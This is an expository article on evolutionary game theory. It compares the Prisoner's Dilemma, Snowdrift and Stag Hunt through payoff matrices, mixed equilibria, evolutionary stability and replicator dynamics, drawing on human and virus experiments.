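# Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Prisoner's Dilemma as models of cooperation: basins of attraction and mixed equilibria

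## The three games and their equilibria

The Prisoner's Dilemma, the Snowdrift game and the Stag Hunt are the standard two-player models of cooperation in game theory and evolutionary biology. In each game, two players independently choose to cooperate or defect, and their choices together determine what each earns. Earnings represent offspring in biology, while in the social sciences they can represent success that other people notice and copy. In both cases, the question is whether cooperation lasts when higher-earning strategies spread through reproduction or imitation.

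In the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperators die out, in Snowdrift they persist alongside defectors, and in the Stag Hunt their survival depends on how common they are at the start. These results describe populations that change over time. They build on an older and simpler analysis that looks for equilibria, which are combinations of choices where no player can gain by changing only their own choice.

Each player earns R ("reward") when both cooperate and P ("punishment") when both defect. When one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator earns S ("sucker's payoff") and the defector earns T ("temptation"). The ranking of these four payoffs determines which game they are playing.

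### Three stories

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), police hold two bank robbers in separate cells, and a prosecutor makes both the same offer. If only one confesses, that robber goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, they get token sentences on a firearms charge. Cooperating with one's accomplice means staying silent. From best to worst, the outcomes for each robber are confessing alone (T), mutual silence (R), mutual confession (P) and staying silent alone (S).

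Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, mathematicians at the RAND Corporation, had two colleagues play the Prisoner's Dilemma a hundred times in a row in early 1950. Albert Tucker added the story about prisoners that spring, for a seminar to psychologists at Stanford. As Kuhn, Harsanyi and colleagues (1994) recount in *The Work of John Nash in Game Theory*, a shortage of offices had put Tucker in the psychology department, and he gave the seminar after someone asked what he was working on.

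In Snowdrift, as Hauert describes it in *Mathematical Models of Cooperation*, two drivers are stuck on either side of a snowdrift, and each can shovel or stay in the car. If both shovel, they share the work and get home. If only one shovels, both still get home, but that driver does all the work. If neither shovels, both stay stuck. The payoffs, from highest to lowest, are T, R, S, P. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma order with S and P swapped, so shovelling alone is now better than nobody shovelling. Doebeli and Hauert (2005), in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner’s Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*, build the payoffs from a benefit b of getting home and a cost c of clearing the road, which the drivers split if both shovel. With b = 4 and c = 2, R = 3, S = 2, T = 4 and P = 0.

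The same structure goes by other names. In Chicken, two drivers race towards each other, and swerving is the cooperative move. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) describes Hawk-Dove, in which two animals contest a resource of value V. Two Doves get V/2 each. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk gets V and the Dove gets nothing. Two Hawks fight at an expected loss, because the harm from an injury exceeds V. If Dove is the cooperative move, the payoffs again rank T, R, S, P from highest to lowest.

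The Stag Hunt comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau's *Discourse on Inequality*, in which a party is hunting a deer, a hare runs past, and one hunter chases it without a thought for the others. Skyrms (2001), in *The Stag Hunt*, points out that the story leaves much unspecified, including what a hare is worth. The game assumes that nobody can catch a stag alone, anybody can catch a hare alone, and a share of the stag is worth more than a hare. The payoffs therefore rank R > T ≥ P > S. In Skyrms's basic version, a hare is worth the same whatever the other hunter does, so T equals P. He also allows T to be a little higher, since a hare hunter whose partner hunts the stag has no competition for the hare. Let a share of the stag be worth 4, and let a hare be worth 3 to a hunter who chases hares alone and 2 when both chase hares.

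For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, use R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Side by side, the three matrices look like this, with each entry the payoff to the player whose move labels the row:

| | Prisoner's Dilemma: other cooperates | Prisoner's Dilemma: other defects | Snowdrift: other cooperates | Snowdrift: other defects | Stag Hunt: other cooperates | Stag Hunt: other defects |
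|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | R = 3 | S = 0 | R = 3 | S = 2 | R = 4 | S = 0 |
| Defect | T = 5 | P = 1 | T = 4 | P = 0 | T = 3 | P = 2 |

### Best replies and pure equilibria

A best reply is the move that gives a player the highest payoff against a given move by the other player. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies that are best replies to each other, so neither player can gain by changing alone. The equilibrium is pure if each player chooses one move without randomizing. Comparing the two numbers in each column of the table reveals the pure equilibria.

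In the Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting gives a higher payoff whatever the other player does. A defector gets 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium, even though both players get 1 from it and would get 3 from mutual cooperation.

In the Stag Hunt, each player's best reply is to match the other's choice. If the other player hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3. If the other player hunts hare, hunting hare yields 2 and hunting stag yields 0. The game therefore has two pure equilibria, one in which both players hunt stag and get 4 each, and one in which both hunt hare and get 2 each. Both players prefer the stag equilibrium, but neither can reach it from the hare equilibrium by switching alone.

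In Snowdrift, the best reply is to do the opposite of the other driver. If the other driver shovels, defecting yields 4 and shovelling yields 3. If the other driver defects, shovelling yields 2 and defecting yields 0. This game too has two pure equilibria, and in each one driver shovels and gets 2 while the other defects and gets 4.

### Temptation and risk

Defection can be attractive for two separate reasons. The first is temptation, which exists when T is above R, so that a player gains by defecting against a cooperator. The second is the risk of cooperating alone, which exists when P is above S, so that a player whose partner defects does better by defecting too. The Prisoner's Dilemma has both, since T exceeds R by 2 and P exceeds S by 1. Snowdrift has only the temptation. In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who deserts a loyal partner gets 3 instead of 4, so the only reason to defect is the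 risk.

Valencia-Romero and Grogan (2024), in *The strategy dynamics of collective systems*, call these differences "greed" and "fear" and use their signs to sort two-player games into four domains. Three contain the games above. The fourth, harmony, has neither greed nor fear, and cooperation is always the best reply. The names describe payoffs, not feelings, so they can also apply to organisms such as penicillin-resistant bacteria, one of Hauert's candidates for the Snowdrift game.

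Changing a single payoff can turn a Stag Hunt into a Prisoner's Dilemma. Skyrms (2024) does this by starting with a Stag Hunt in which R = 3, S = 1, T = 2 and P = 2, then raising only T, from 2 to 4. The change matters for promoting cooperation because reassuring players about their partners reduces risk but not temptation. A hunter who is sure the partner will hunt stag does the same, but a prisoner who is sure of the accomplice's silence still does better by confessing, and a driver in Snowdrift who is sure the other will shovel does better by staying in the car.

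In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who has no such assurance about the partner, and thinks the partner equally likely to hunt stag or hare, expects a payoff of 2 from hunting stag and 2.5 from hunting hare. Hunting hare is therefore the risk-dominant choice.

### Mixed equilibria

Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt each have one more equilibrium, in mixed strategies. A player using a mixed strategy cooperates with some probability x and defects otherwise. A player has reason to do this only if both moves have the same expected payoff; otherwise, it would be better to always choose the move with the higher one. This is the indifference condition. It means each player's x must be the value that makes the *other* player indifferent.

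In Snowdrift, if the other driver shovels with probability x, shovelling earns an expected 3x + 2(1 − x) = 2 + x, and staying in the car earns 4x. These are equal when x = 2/3, and each player then earns 8/3 on average.

In the Stag Hunt, hunting stag earns 4x, and hunting hare earns 3x + 2(1 − x), or 2 + x. Setting these equal gives the same equation as before with its sides exchanged, so x is again 2/3 and each player again earns 8/3.

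In the Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperating earns 3x and defecting earns 1 + 4x. Defecting earns more for every x from 0 to 1, so the game has no mixed equilibrium.

The general condition shows why the numbers coincide. Both moves pay the same when

x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P) = 0.

R − T is the cooperator's advantage when common, since it compares the payoffs of a cooperator and a lone defector among cooperators. S − P is the cooperator's advantage when rare. A solution strictly between 0 and 1 exists only if the two have opposite signs. They are −1 and +2 in Snowdrift, and +1 and −2 in the Stag Hunt. These two games have the same solution because reversing both signs doesn't change it. The Prisoner's Dilemma has no such solution because both values are negative, at −2 and −1.

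### Who does the mixing?

Drivers can shovel two thirds of the time in two ways. Each driver may randomise, shovelling with probability two thirds, or two thirds of drivers may always shovel while the rest never do. A driver who meets a random member of either population has a two-in-three chance of meeting someone who shovels, so the expected payoffs are the same. In the second case, x is the share of cooperators.

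Nash described the population interpretation in his 1950 doctoral thesis, calling it "mass action". As Kuhn and colleagues describe it, the players don't need to know the game's structure or be good at reasoning. They play repeatedly and learn from experience which moves give good payoffs. But the passage stayed in the unpublished thesis, and when the biologists John Maynard Smith and George Price applied games to animal conflict in 1973, they did not at first realise that their central concept was related to Nash's.

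Nash imagined a separate population for each position in the game, whereas the usual biological model draws both players from a single population. If players in a single population cannot tell which of them is which, they have no way to settle who shovels, and Snowdrift's two unequal equilibria disappear. Roca and colleagues therefore find no pure equilibrium in Hawk-Dove, because they count a strategy as an equilibrium only if it is a best reply to itself. The unequal equilibria still exist for two players who can tell their positions apart.

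A mixed equilibrium also looks precarious. If both moves give the same payoff, so does every mix of them, and a player loses nothing by switching to another mix. John Harsanyi answered this worry by showing that almost all Nash equilibria can be interpreted as pure equilibria of a suitable game whose payoffs fluctuate at random, so that every player has a single best move at any moment. Biologists instead made the test for an equilibrium stricter.

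### Evolutionary stability

A strategy can be a Nash equilibrium even if another strategy does equally well against it, and the other strategy may then be able to spread. Suppose that two A-players earn 2 each when they meet and that every other pairing earns both players 1. A population of only B-players is in equilibrium, since a lone A also earns 1. But once there are a few A-players, those who meet each other earn 2, so A spreads.

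An evolutionarily stable strategy is one that, once common in a very large population, keeps out every rare alternative. The idea was largely Price's, as Maynard Smith acknowledged. Rare mutants nearly always meet the common strategy, so the common strategy is stable if its payoff against itself is higher than the mutant's payoff against it. If those payoffs are equal, the rare meetings between mutants and the common strategy matter, and the common strategy's payoff against the mutant must be higher than the mutant's payoff against its own kind.

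In the Prisoner's Dilemma, universal defection is an equilibrium because a defector among defectors earns 1 and would earn 0 by cooperating. The Stag Hunt has two such equilibria. When everyone hunts stag, each player earns 4 and would earn 3 by switching to hare. When everyone hunts hare, each earns 2 and would earn 0 by switching to stag. In Snowdrift, neither strategy is an equilibrium when everyone plays it, because a lone shirker among shovellers earns 4 while they earn 3, and a lone shoveller among shirkers earns 2 while they earn 0.

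Nash's condition does not distinguish the two remaining equilibria, which are both mixed. In each, two thirds of players cooperate, the payoff is 8/3, and every player is indifferent between cooperating and defecting. The tie-breaking step of the stability test does separate them, by comparing what the mixture earns against a mutant with what the mutant earns against itself. In Snowdrift, the mixture earns 10/3 against a pure cooperator, who earns 3 against another cooperator, and 4/3 against a pure defector, who earns 0 against another defector, so neither can invade. In the Stag Hunt, the mixture earns 11/3 against a pure cooperator, compared with the cooperator's 4, and 2/3 against a pure defector, compared with the defector's 2, so both can invade. Against a mutant that cooperates with any other probability q, the mixture does better by 3(q − 2/3)² in Snowdrift and worse by the same amount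 in the Stag Hunt.

This is progress, but the test is still static. It doesn't describe how the shares of the strategies change, and in the Stag Hunt both stag and hare pass it. Macy and Flache (2002), in *Learning dynamics in social dilemmas*, make a similar criticism of Nash equilibrium, which in their view reveals little about how a population gets from one equilibrium to another. The test also doesn't identify each outcome's basin of attraction, the set of starting shares of cooperators from which a population ends up there. Finding a basin requires a rule of change, such as the replicator equation, under which a strategy spreads when it earns more than the population average. Suppose two populations both start with half cooperators, one playing Snowdrift and the other the Stag Hunt. Each game has an equilibrium at two thirds cooperators, but the indifference condition doesn't determine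 whether either population will get there.

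## How selection moves a population in each game

When half the population cooperates at the start, the share of cooperators rises to two thirds in Snowdrift and stays there, but falls to zero in the Stag Hunt. Both results follow from the replicator equation, which the mathematicians Peter Taylor and Leo Jonker proposed in 1978.

### What the equation assumes

Roca and colleagues list four assumptions behind the equation. The population is infinitely large, so luck averages out and shares change smoothly. Individuals meet at random, so each faces the same mix of partners. There is no mutation, so a strategy grows only by reproduction or copying and never returns once it has died out. Finally, growth is linear in payoff, so doubling a strategy's lead over the average doubles its growth.

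Roca and colleagues think the lack of mutation is one of the less harmful of these assumptions, since one can add mutation to the equation. Finite population size matters more because it lets chance decide some outcomes. Cooperators who meet each other more often than at random can also survive where they would die out under the equation. The second assumption also requires individuals to play often enough before selection acts for good and bad luck with partners to even out. If selection acts after only a few encounters, defectors can win even in the harmony game, where cooperating is always the better reply.

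### Deriving the equation for two strategies

With a share x of cooperators, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The replicator equation sets the growth of the cooperators' share, per cooperator, equal to their lead over the population average:

rate of change of x = x × (cooperators' payoff − average payoff).

The average gives weight x to the cooperators' payoff and weight 1 − x to the defectors'. Cooperators therefore lead the average by 1 − x times their lead over defectors. Putting in the payoffs gives

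rate of change of x = x(1 − x)[x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)].

The factor x(1 − x) affects only the speed of change. It is largest when the population is evenly split and shrinks to zero at both ends, where one strategy has no players left to reproduce. The square bracket is the cooperator's advantage over a defector, and its sign determines the direction of change. The indifference condition sets this same expression to zero, so a population at a mixed equilibrium does not change.

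The bracket depends on the four payoffs only through the advantage when rare, S − P, and the advantage when common, R − T. It changes linearly from S − P at x = 0 to R − T at x = 1. Because only these two differences matter, Hauert (2003), in *2×2 games*, can set R to 1 and P to 0 and still cover every game in which mutual cooperation gives a higher payoff than mutual defection.

The two differences don't determine how well off anyone is. Subtracting 3 from both R and T in the running Prisoner's Dilemma gives R = 0, T = 2, S = 0 and P = 1. The equation stays the same and cooperators still die out, but mutual defection now gives a higher payoff than mutual cooperation. For the outcome to be a dilemma, R must also be greater than P.

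### Four cases

The signs of the two advantages give four cases.

| Advantage when rare (S − P) | Advantage when common (R − T) | Game | Where selection takes the population |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Negative | Prisoner's Dilemma | Everyone defects |
| Positive | Negative | Snowdrift | A stable mixture at x* |
| Negative | Positive | Stag Hunt | Everyone cooperates from above x*, everyone defects from below it |
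| Positive | Positive | Harmony | Everyone cooperates |

Hauert links the harmony game to what biologists call by-product mutualism, in which individuals help others simply by doing what is best for themselves.

Setting the bracket to zero and solving for x gives the mixed equilibrium:

x* = (S − P) / [(S − P) − (R − T)].

When the two advantages have opposite signs, x* lies between 0 and 1, and its stability depends on which advantage is positive. If cooperators do better than defectors when rare and worse when common, a population below x* gains cooperators and one above x* loses them, so the population returns to x* from either side. If cooperators do worse when rare and better when common, any deviation from x* grows, so x* is a threshold. Hauert (2004), in *Well-mixed populations*, gives a matching test in which universal defection is stable if P > S, universal cooperation is stable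 if R > T, and the mixture is stable when both of these states are unstable.

For the running matrices, the cooperator's advantage is −x − 1 in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 2 − 3x in Snowdrift and 3x − 2 in the Stag Hunt. The last two expressions are zero at x = 2/3. Starting the three populations on either side of that point, at 0.6 and 0.7, separates the games:

| Game | Advantage at 0.6 | Rate of change at 0.6 | Advantage at 0.7 | Rate of change at 0.7 | Final share of cooperators |
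|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | −1.6 | −0.384 | −1.7 | −0.357 | 0 from both |
| Snowdrift | +0.2 | +0.048 | −0.1 | −0.021 | 2/3 from both |
| Stag Hunt | −0.2 | −0.048 | +0.1 | +0.021 | 0 from 0.6, 1 from 0.7 |

The Stag Hunt rates are the Snowdrift rates with their signs reversed, so with these payoffs a population in one game follows the same path as in the other, but in the opposite direction. One unit of time is how long a payoff lead of 1 takes to multiply the ratio of cooperators to defectors by e, or about 2.7. The share of cooperators takes 3.3 units to fall from 0.6 to 0.1 in the Stag Hunt, and the same time to rise from 0.1 to 0.6 in Snowdrift. In about one unit, a small deviation from the equilibrium at two thirds halves in Snowdrift and doubles in the Stag Hunt.

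### The plane of games

Every game of this kind can be plotted as a point, with the advantage when common on the horizontal axis and the advantage when rare on the vertical axis. The Prisoner's Dilemma takes up the lower left quadrant, Snowdrift the upper left, the Stag Hunt the lower right and Harmony the upper right. The running examples of the first three games are at (−2, −1), (−1, 2) and (1, −2), respectively.

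Only the ratio of the two advantages affects x*, so all games on the same ray from the origin share a mixed equilibrium, and populations move towards or away from it faster in games further out. Across the Snowdrift quadrant, the stable share of cooperators rises from almost none near the Prisoner's Dilemma to almost all near Harmony. In the Stag Hunt quadrant, the threshold rises towards 1 as the game approaches the Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperation's basin of attraction shrinks to nothing. A game that changes from a Prisoner's Dilemma to Harmony must cross one of the other two quadrants, unless both advantages change sign at once. *Evolutionary path from a prisoner’s dilemma to a harmony game* follows a route through Hawk-Dove, the animal-conflict version of Snowdrift.

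Additive payoffs, in which cooperating costs the actor c and gives the partner b whatever the partner does, never produce Snowdrift or the Stag Hunt. *Cooperative Virus-Virus Interactions*, a review of cooperation and cheating among viruses, uses these payoffs for its Prisoner's Dilemma. A cooperator earns exactly c less than a defector whatever share of the population cooperates, so both advantages equal −c and the game lies on the map's diagonal. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, shows that pairwise interactions with additive payoffs always give either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a harmony game. A game can leave the diagonal only if the value of cooperating depends on what the partner does. In Snowdrift, a second shoveller adds less than the first because one can clear the road alone, whereas a stag hunter achieves nothing without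 a partner.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma under selection

Hauert illustrates the Prisoner's Dilemma with a simulation that starts with 99 per cent cooperators. With the running payoffs, a cooperator in this population earns 2.97 on average, because it almost always meets another cooperator, while a defector earns 4.96. The defectors' lead is 1 + x, so it is largest when cooperators are most common and never drops below 1. The ratio of cooperators to defectors therefore shrinks by at least a factor of e in every unit of time, whatever it was at the start.

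With these payoffs the equation has an exact solution, in which x/√(1 − x²) shrinks by a factor of e per unit of time. From 99 per cent it gives:

| Time | Share of cooperators | Cooperators' payoff | Defectors' payoff | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.990 | 2.97 | 4.96 | 2.99 |
| 1 | 0.932 | 2.80 | 4.73 | 2.93 |
| 2 | 0.689 | 2.07 | 3.75 | 2.59 |
| 3 | 0.330 | 0.99 | 2.32 | 1.88 |
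| 4 | 0.127 | 0.38 | 1.51 | 1.37 |
| 5 | 0.047 | 0.14 | 1.19 | 1.14 |

The decline starts slowly because there are few defectors to reproduce. A population with no defectors would stay that way, but only because the equation leaves out mutation.

By time 5 even the defectors earn less than half of what the cooperators earned at the start. Selection has favoured the strategy with the higher payoff at every moment, and in doing so has lowered everyone's payoff. Suppose one individual switches from cooperating to defecting when the share of cooperators is x. It gains 1 + x. Partners who cooperate now get 0 instead of 3, and partners who defect get 1 instead of 5, so the average loss to partners is 4 − x. This loss exceeds the gain whenever x is below 1.5, and so at every possible share. But the gain goes entirely to a defector, while the loss falls on whoever meets the switcher, cooperator or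 defector, and so does little to change which strategy is ahead.

This is compatible with the geneticist Ronald Fisher's theorem that the mean fitness of a population never falls. In a game, a type's fitness depends on how common the other types are, and Roca and colleagues explain that the theorem applies to a setting where it doesn't.

The average payoff can rise before it falls. If T + S is greater than 2R, a cooperator and a defector earn more between them than two cooperators do, so the first few defectors raise the average. It still ends at P, which is lower than the R that each player earned when everyone cooperated.

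### Other rules of change

Linear growth is the most arbitrary of the four assumptions. People who copy each other may ignore small differences in payoff or overreact to large ones. With two strategies, this changes the speed of selection but not the end points, as long as the strategy with the higher payoff always gains and the population moves in small enough steps. A single number, x, describes the population, and the sign of the cooperator's advantage determines whether x rises or falls. Any copying rule that meets these conditions therefore reaches the same end points from the same basins.

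For example, suppose generations are separate and drivers in Snowdrift leave offspring in proportion to their payoffs. The ratio of cooperators to defectors then rises from 1.5 (x = 0.6) to 1.625 in the next generation, then to 1.72, and on towards 2, which is again x = 2/3. The condition about small steps matters, though. If every driver at x = 0.6 switched at once to the strategy that currently pays more, everyone would shovel. Defecting would then pay more, so everyone would stay in the car, and the population would alternate between all shovelling and all staying in the car forever.

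With three strategies, knowing which ones earn more is no longer enough to determine the population's path. In Rock-Paper-Scissors, for example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie, the three strategies' payoffs add up to zero whatever the mixture, and the population average is zero. Under the replicator equation, the three per-head growth rates therefore add up to zero, which keeps the product of the three shares constant. A population that starts away from the even mixture circles it without converging to it.

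Suppose the same population reproduces in separate generations, with offspring in proportion to 2 plus the payoff. Each generation then multiplies the product of the shares by three factors that average 1. Three such factors multiply to less than 1 unless they are all equal, so the product of the shares keeps shrinking and the population spirals outwards, with each strategy in turn coming closer to extinction. Both rules favour the better-paid strategies, but the move to separate generations changes the outcome here, while it made no difference to the end point in Snowdrift.

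### People in all four quadrants

In *Humans display a reduced set of consistent behavioral phenotypes in dyadic games* (2016), Poncela-Casasnovas, Gutiérrez-Roig and colleagues had 541 visitors to a fair in Barcelona play games from across the whole payoff map. They fixed R at 10 and P at 5 and varied T from 5 to 15 and S from 0 to 10 in steps of 1, giving 121 games. In each round, a player faced a random partner in a randomly chosen game. The two moves were shown as colours to avoid hinting at which was cooperative, and points earned tickets in a lottery for 50-euro shopping vouchers. The players made a total of 8,366 choices.

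Over the whole grid they cooperated 49 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent in theory. This agreement is an accident of averaging, as the separate quadrants show:

| Game | Observed cooperation | Average over the symmetric equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.29 | 0 |
| Snowdrift | 0.40 | 0.5 |
| Stag Hunt | 0.46 | 0.5 |
| Harmony | 0.80 | 1 |

As expected, cooperation was least common in the quadrant where both advantages are negative and most common where both are positive. But players still cooperated in nearly three in ten choices in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and they defected in one in five in the harmony game, where defecting can only lower a player's own payoff.

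Poncela-Casasnovas and colleagues then used an algorithm without predefined types to group the players by how often they cooperated in each quadrant. The group they named Optimists, 20 per cent of the players, cooperated when R was above T and defected otherwise, aiming for the highest payoff. The Pessimists, another 21 per cent, cooperated when S was above P and defected otherwise, which avoided the worst outcome. In the terms of the map, Optimists responded to the advantage when common and Pessimists to the advantage when rare. The largest group, the Envious, made up 30 per cent and cooperated only where S was at least as high as T, so that the partner could not come out ahead. A further 17 per cent cooperated almost everywhere, and 12 per cent cooperated about half the time in every game.

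These rules explain most of the pattern. If everyone followed their group's rule exactly, cooperation would be 23 per cent in the Prisoner's Dilemma, 44 per cent in Snowdrift and 43 per cent in the Stag Hunt, within about six points of the observed figures. No group took both advantages into account in the way the theory describes.

The experiment is a weak test of the replicator equation, however, because the game and the partner changed every round, so no strategy had a chance to spread through a population playing one fixed game. The results show how people choose when they meet a new game, which could set the starting share of each strategy in a population, but they don't show how those shares would change from there.

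### Viruses in a Prisoner's Dilemma

Selection does change populations of phi-6, a virus that infects bacteria. When several of these viruses enter the same cell, they share the proteins each one makes. A virus that makes plenty is in effect a cooperator, and one that makes less but takes a larger share is a defector.

Paul Turner and Lin Chao evolved six lineages of the virus phi-6 for 250 generations, three with 0.002 viruses per bacterial cell and three with five, as described in *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus* (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024). According to *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus* (McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner, 2008), about 99.9 per cent of infected cells should contain a single virus in the first condition, and about 97 per cent should contain two or three in the second. The viruses from the second condition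 became better at growing in shared cells but did poorly when each had a cell to itself.

Turner and Chao turned this into a payoff matrix in a 1999 paper. They mixed one of the evolved viruses with its ancestor at five starting shares, from 10 to 90 per cent, and measured how fast the evolved virus grew relative to the ancestor in crowded cells. Its advantage shrank as it became more common but never disappeared. A line fitted to the measurements put its relative fitness at 1.99 when it was very rare and 1.28 when it had almost taken over. In a separate test, where the two kinds infected different cells, the evolved virus had only 0.83 times the ancestor's fitness. An ancestor surrounded by evolved viruses therefore has an even lower fitness of 0.83/1.28, or 0.65.

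With the ancestor as the cooperator, this gives R = 1, S = 0.65, T = 1.99 and P = 0.83, the order of a Prisoner's Dilemma. The cooperator's advantage is −0.99 when it is common and −0.18 when it is rare, so the game is much closer to the Snowdrift border than to the Stag Hunt border. Which side of the Snowdrift border it falls on depends on the figure of 1.28, which is extrapolated beyond the measured shares, though the 95 per cent confidence band around the line stays above 1 throughout. The two-player game is also an approximation, since some cells contain three viruses.

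T + S is 2.64 here, more than 2R, so the first defectors raise the population's mean fitness. On these payoffs it would rise from 1 to about 1.13, when about 60 per cent of the viruses are still cooperators, and then fall to 0.83. The crowded lineages did gain fitness at first and lose it later, which puzzled Turner and Chao. The payoffs would produce such a reversal, although ordinary adaptation to the laboratory could also explain the early gain.

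It is still unclear how the evolved virus cheats. Singhal and colleagues think it may be poor at making protein shells but good at getting its own genome into shells made by others. According to preliminary data, its weakness when alone comes from one of its three genome segments.

Turner and Chao then asked whether the game could change. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), they grew the ancestor under strictly clonal conditions, so that viruses shared cells only with their own kin, and set the resulting cooperators against the cheaters. Under the new payoffs, the two were predicted to coexist. McBride and colleagues summarize the two results as showing that cheaters can displace the original ancestor but can't keep out cooperators that have evolved further. On the map, S − P has changed from negative to positive, moving the game up into the Snowdrift quadrant.

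Coexistence here is predicted from measured payoffs, but some evidence from the original crowded lineages also supports it. In preliminary sequencing, McBride and colleagues found that the mutations characteristic of the cheaters at generation 200 were no longer in the majority by generation 300. They suggest that the cheaters had shrunk to a minority.

More extreme cheats are not in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Many viruses produce defective mutants that have lost essential genes and can't reproduce without a complete virus in the same cell. Domingo-Calap, Mora-Quilis and Sanjuán (2020) point out in *Social Bacteriophages* that such a mutant has a fitness of zero among its own kind. P is then 0, so S is above P for any complete virus that manages to reproduce among defective ones, and the defective viruses can never take over completely.

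Chao and Elena (2017) connect these cases in *Nonlinear trade-offs allow the cooperation game to evolve*, which models viruses that divide their effort between copying their own genomes and making shared proteins. With two viruses per cell, the game is a harmony game, with payoffs R = 0.250, T = 0.245, S = 0.205 and P = 0.200. Adding a third virus makes it a Prisoner's Dilemma, with T = 0.178, R = 0.167, P = 0.111 and S = 0.106. Chao and Elena then let viruses that had stopped making proteins delete the genes for them, which left a shorter genome that copies faster. In their simulation with eight viruses per cell, the population split into these extreme defectors and a second lineage that made more protein than before, and each could invade a population of the other.

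## Snowdrift: cooperators and defectors in a stable mixture

In Snowdrift, cooperators and defectors can each invade a population of the other, as Chao and Elena's two virus lineages could. Chance eventually removes one type from a finite population, but in a very large one they coexist indefinitely, in proportions that depend on how much effort the work takes.

### Sharing the cost

With a benefit b of getting home and a cost c that the drivers split if both shovel, the payoffs are R = b − c/2, S = b − c, T = b and P = 0. A cooperator's advantage is b − c when rare and −c/2 when common, and the formula for the mixed equilibrium becomes

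x* = (b − c) / (b − c + c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c).

With b = 4 and c = 2, this is 1 − 2/6, or 2/3, as before. Keeping b at 4 and changing c gives:

| Cost c | Advantage when rare | Advantage when common | Final share of cooperators | Average payoff there | Payoff if all cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | −0.5 | 0.86 | 3.43 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 3 |
| 3 | 1 | −1.5 | 0.40 | 1.60 | 2.5 |
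| 3.9 | 0.1 | −1.95 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 2.05 |
| 5 | −1 | −2.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

As c approaches b, a lone shoveller's net gain from getting home and the stable share of cooperators both shrink towards zero. Once c exceeds b, shovelling alone is worse than staying stuck, so S is below P. The game is then a Prisoner's Dilemma as long as c stays below 2b, because two drivers who split the work are still better off than if both stayed stuck. On the map of games, raising c moves the game in a straight line from the Harmony border, through the running example at (−1, 2), and across the Prisoner's Dilemma border at (−2, 0).

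Some cooperators survive in Snowdrift, but their survival doesn't mean that the population is doing well. At the mixture, where two thirds of drivers shovel, everyone earns 8/3 on average, compared with 3 if all cooperated. The whole difference comes from pairs in which nobody shovels, because any other pair earns 2b − c in total, whether one driver shovels or both do. One pair in nine stays stuck, so the average payoff is one ninth lower than under full cooperation. At a cost of 3.9, about nine pairs in ten stay stuck, and the population earns less than a tenth of what full cooperation would give it.

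Full cooperation doesn't always give the highest average payoff either. With cost-sharing, T + S equals 2R exactly, so a population gains nothing by replacing pairs of shovellers with single ones. Suppose instead that two shovellers get in each other's way and each bear a cost of 1.5, which lowers R to 2.5. T + S is then 6, while 2R is only 5. The average payoff is highest when six drivers in seven shovel, at 2.57, compared with 2.5 when all do. Selection leads to a lower share, four in seven, where everyone earns 2.29. The stable mixture in Snowdrift always gives a lower payoff than full cooperation, because everyone in it earns the same as a shoveller, whose payoff is an average of R and the smaller S. In *A Mixture of “Cheats” and “Co-Operators” Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*, MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) use experiments and a model to show that yeast populations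 can do best when some cells don't cooperate.

### One population or two

The mixture is stable only if the drivers form a single population. Suppose instead that uphill drivers meet only downhill drivers, and that drivers copy only successful drivers from their own side. At first, 70 per cent of uphill drivers and 60 per cent of downhill drivers shovel. Uphill drivers gain 2 − 3 × 0.6 = 0.2 by shovelling, so more of them do it. For downhill drivers the gain is 2 − 3 × 0.7 = −0.1, so fewer of them do it. Both changes widen the gap between the two shares, until all uphill drivers shovel and all downhill drivers stay in their cars.

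In a single population, a surplus of cooperators makes cooperating less worthwhile, which corrects the surplus. With two populations, a surplus on one side makes cooperating less worthwhile for the other side, and the resulting shortage there makes it more worthwhile for the first. When both shares of cooperators are near two thirds, their average still returns to equilibrium, with its deviation halving in about one unit of time, but any gap between them doubles in the same time. The two sides would settle at the mixture only if their shares were exactly equal. Otherwise, under the replicator equation, the side that starts with more cooperators ends up all cooperators and the other all defectors.

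That side earns 2 and the other earns 4. The average is 3, the same as under full cooperation, because no pair stays stuck. Separate roles therefore remove the inefficiency of the mixture but make the payoffs unequal.

A single population can avoid both if its members swap roles. Doebeli and Hauert describe a strategy called Bourgeois, which fights when it holds a territory and retreats when it is the intruder. The equivalent rule in Snowdrift is that the uphill driver shovels. If each driver is uphill half the time, drivers who follow the rule earn 3 on average. Among them, a driver who always shovels earns 2.5 and one who never shovels earns 2, so the rule is evolutionarily stable. Two drivers who meet repeatedly could also take turns.

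Many real populations fall between these cases, because individuals meet both their own group and another one. Benndorf, Martínez-Martínez and Normann, in *Equilibrium selection with coupled populations in hawk-dove games*, link the two cases with a single parameter, k, the share of an individual's meetings that are with the other group. They find three ranges of k with different outcomes. With the running Snowdrift payoffs, both groups of drivers settle at two thirds cooperators if k is below one half. If k is between one half and two thirds, one group cooperates fully while the other remains mixed. Above two thirds, one group cooperates fully and the other defects fully.

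### Hawks and Doves in the laboratory

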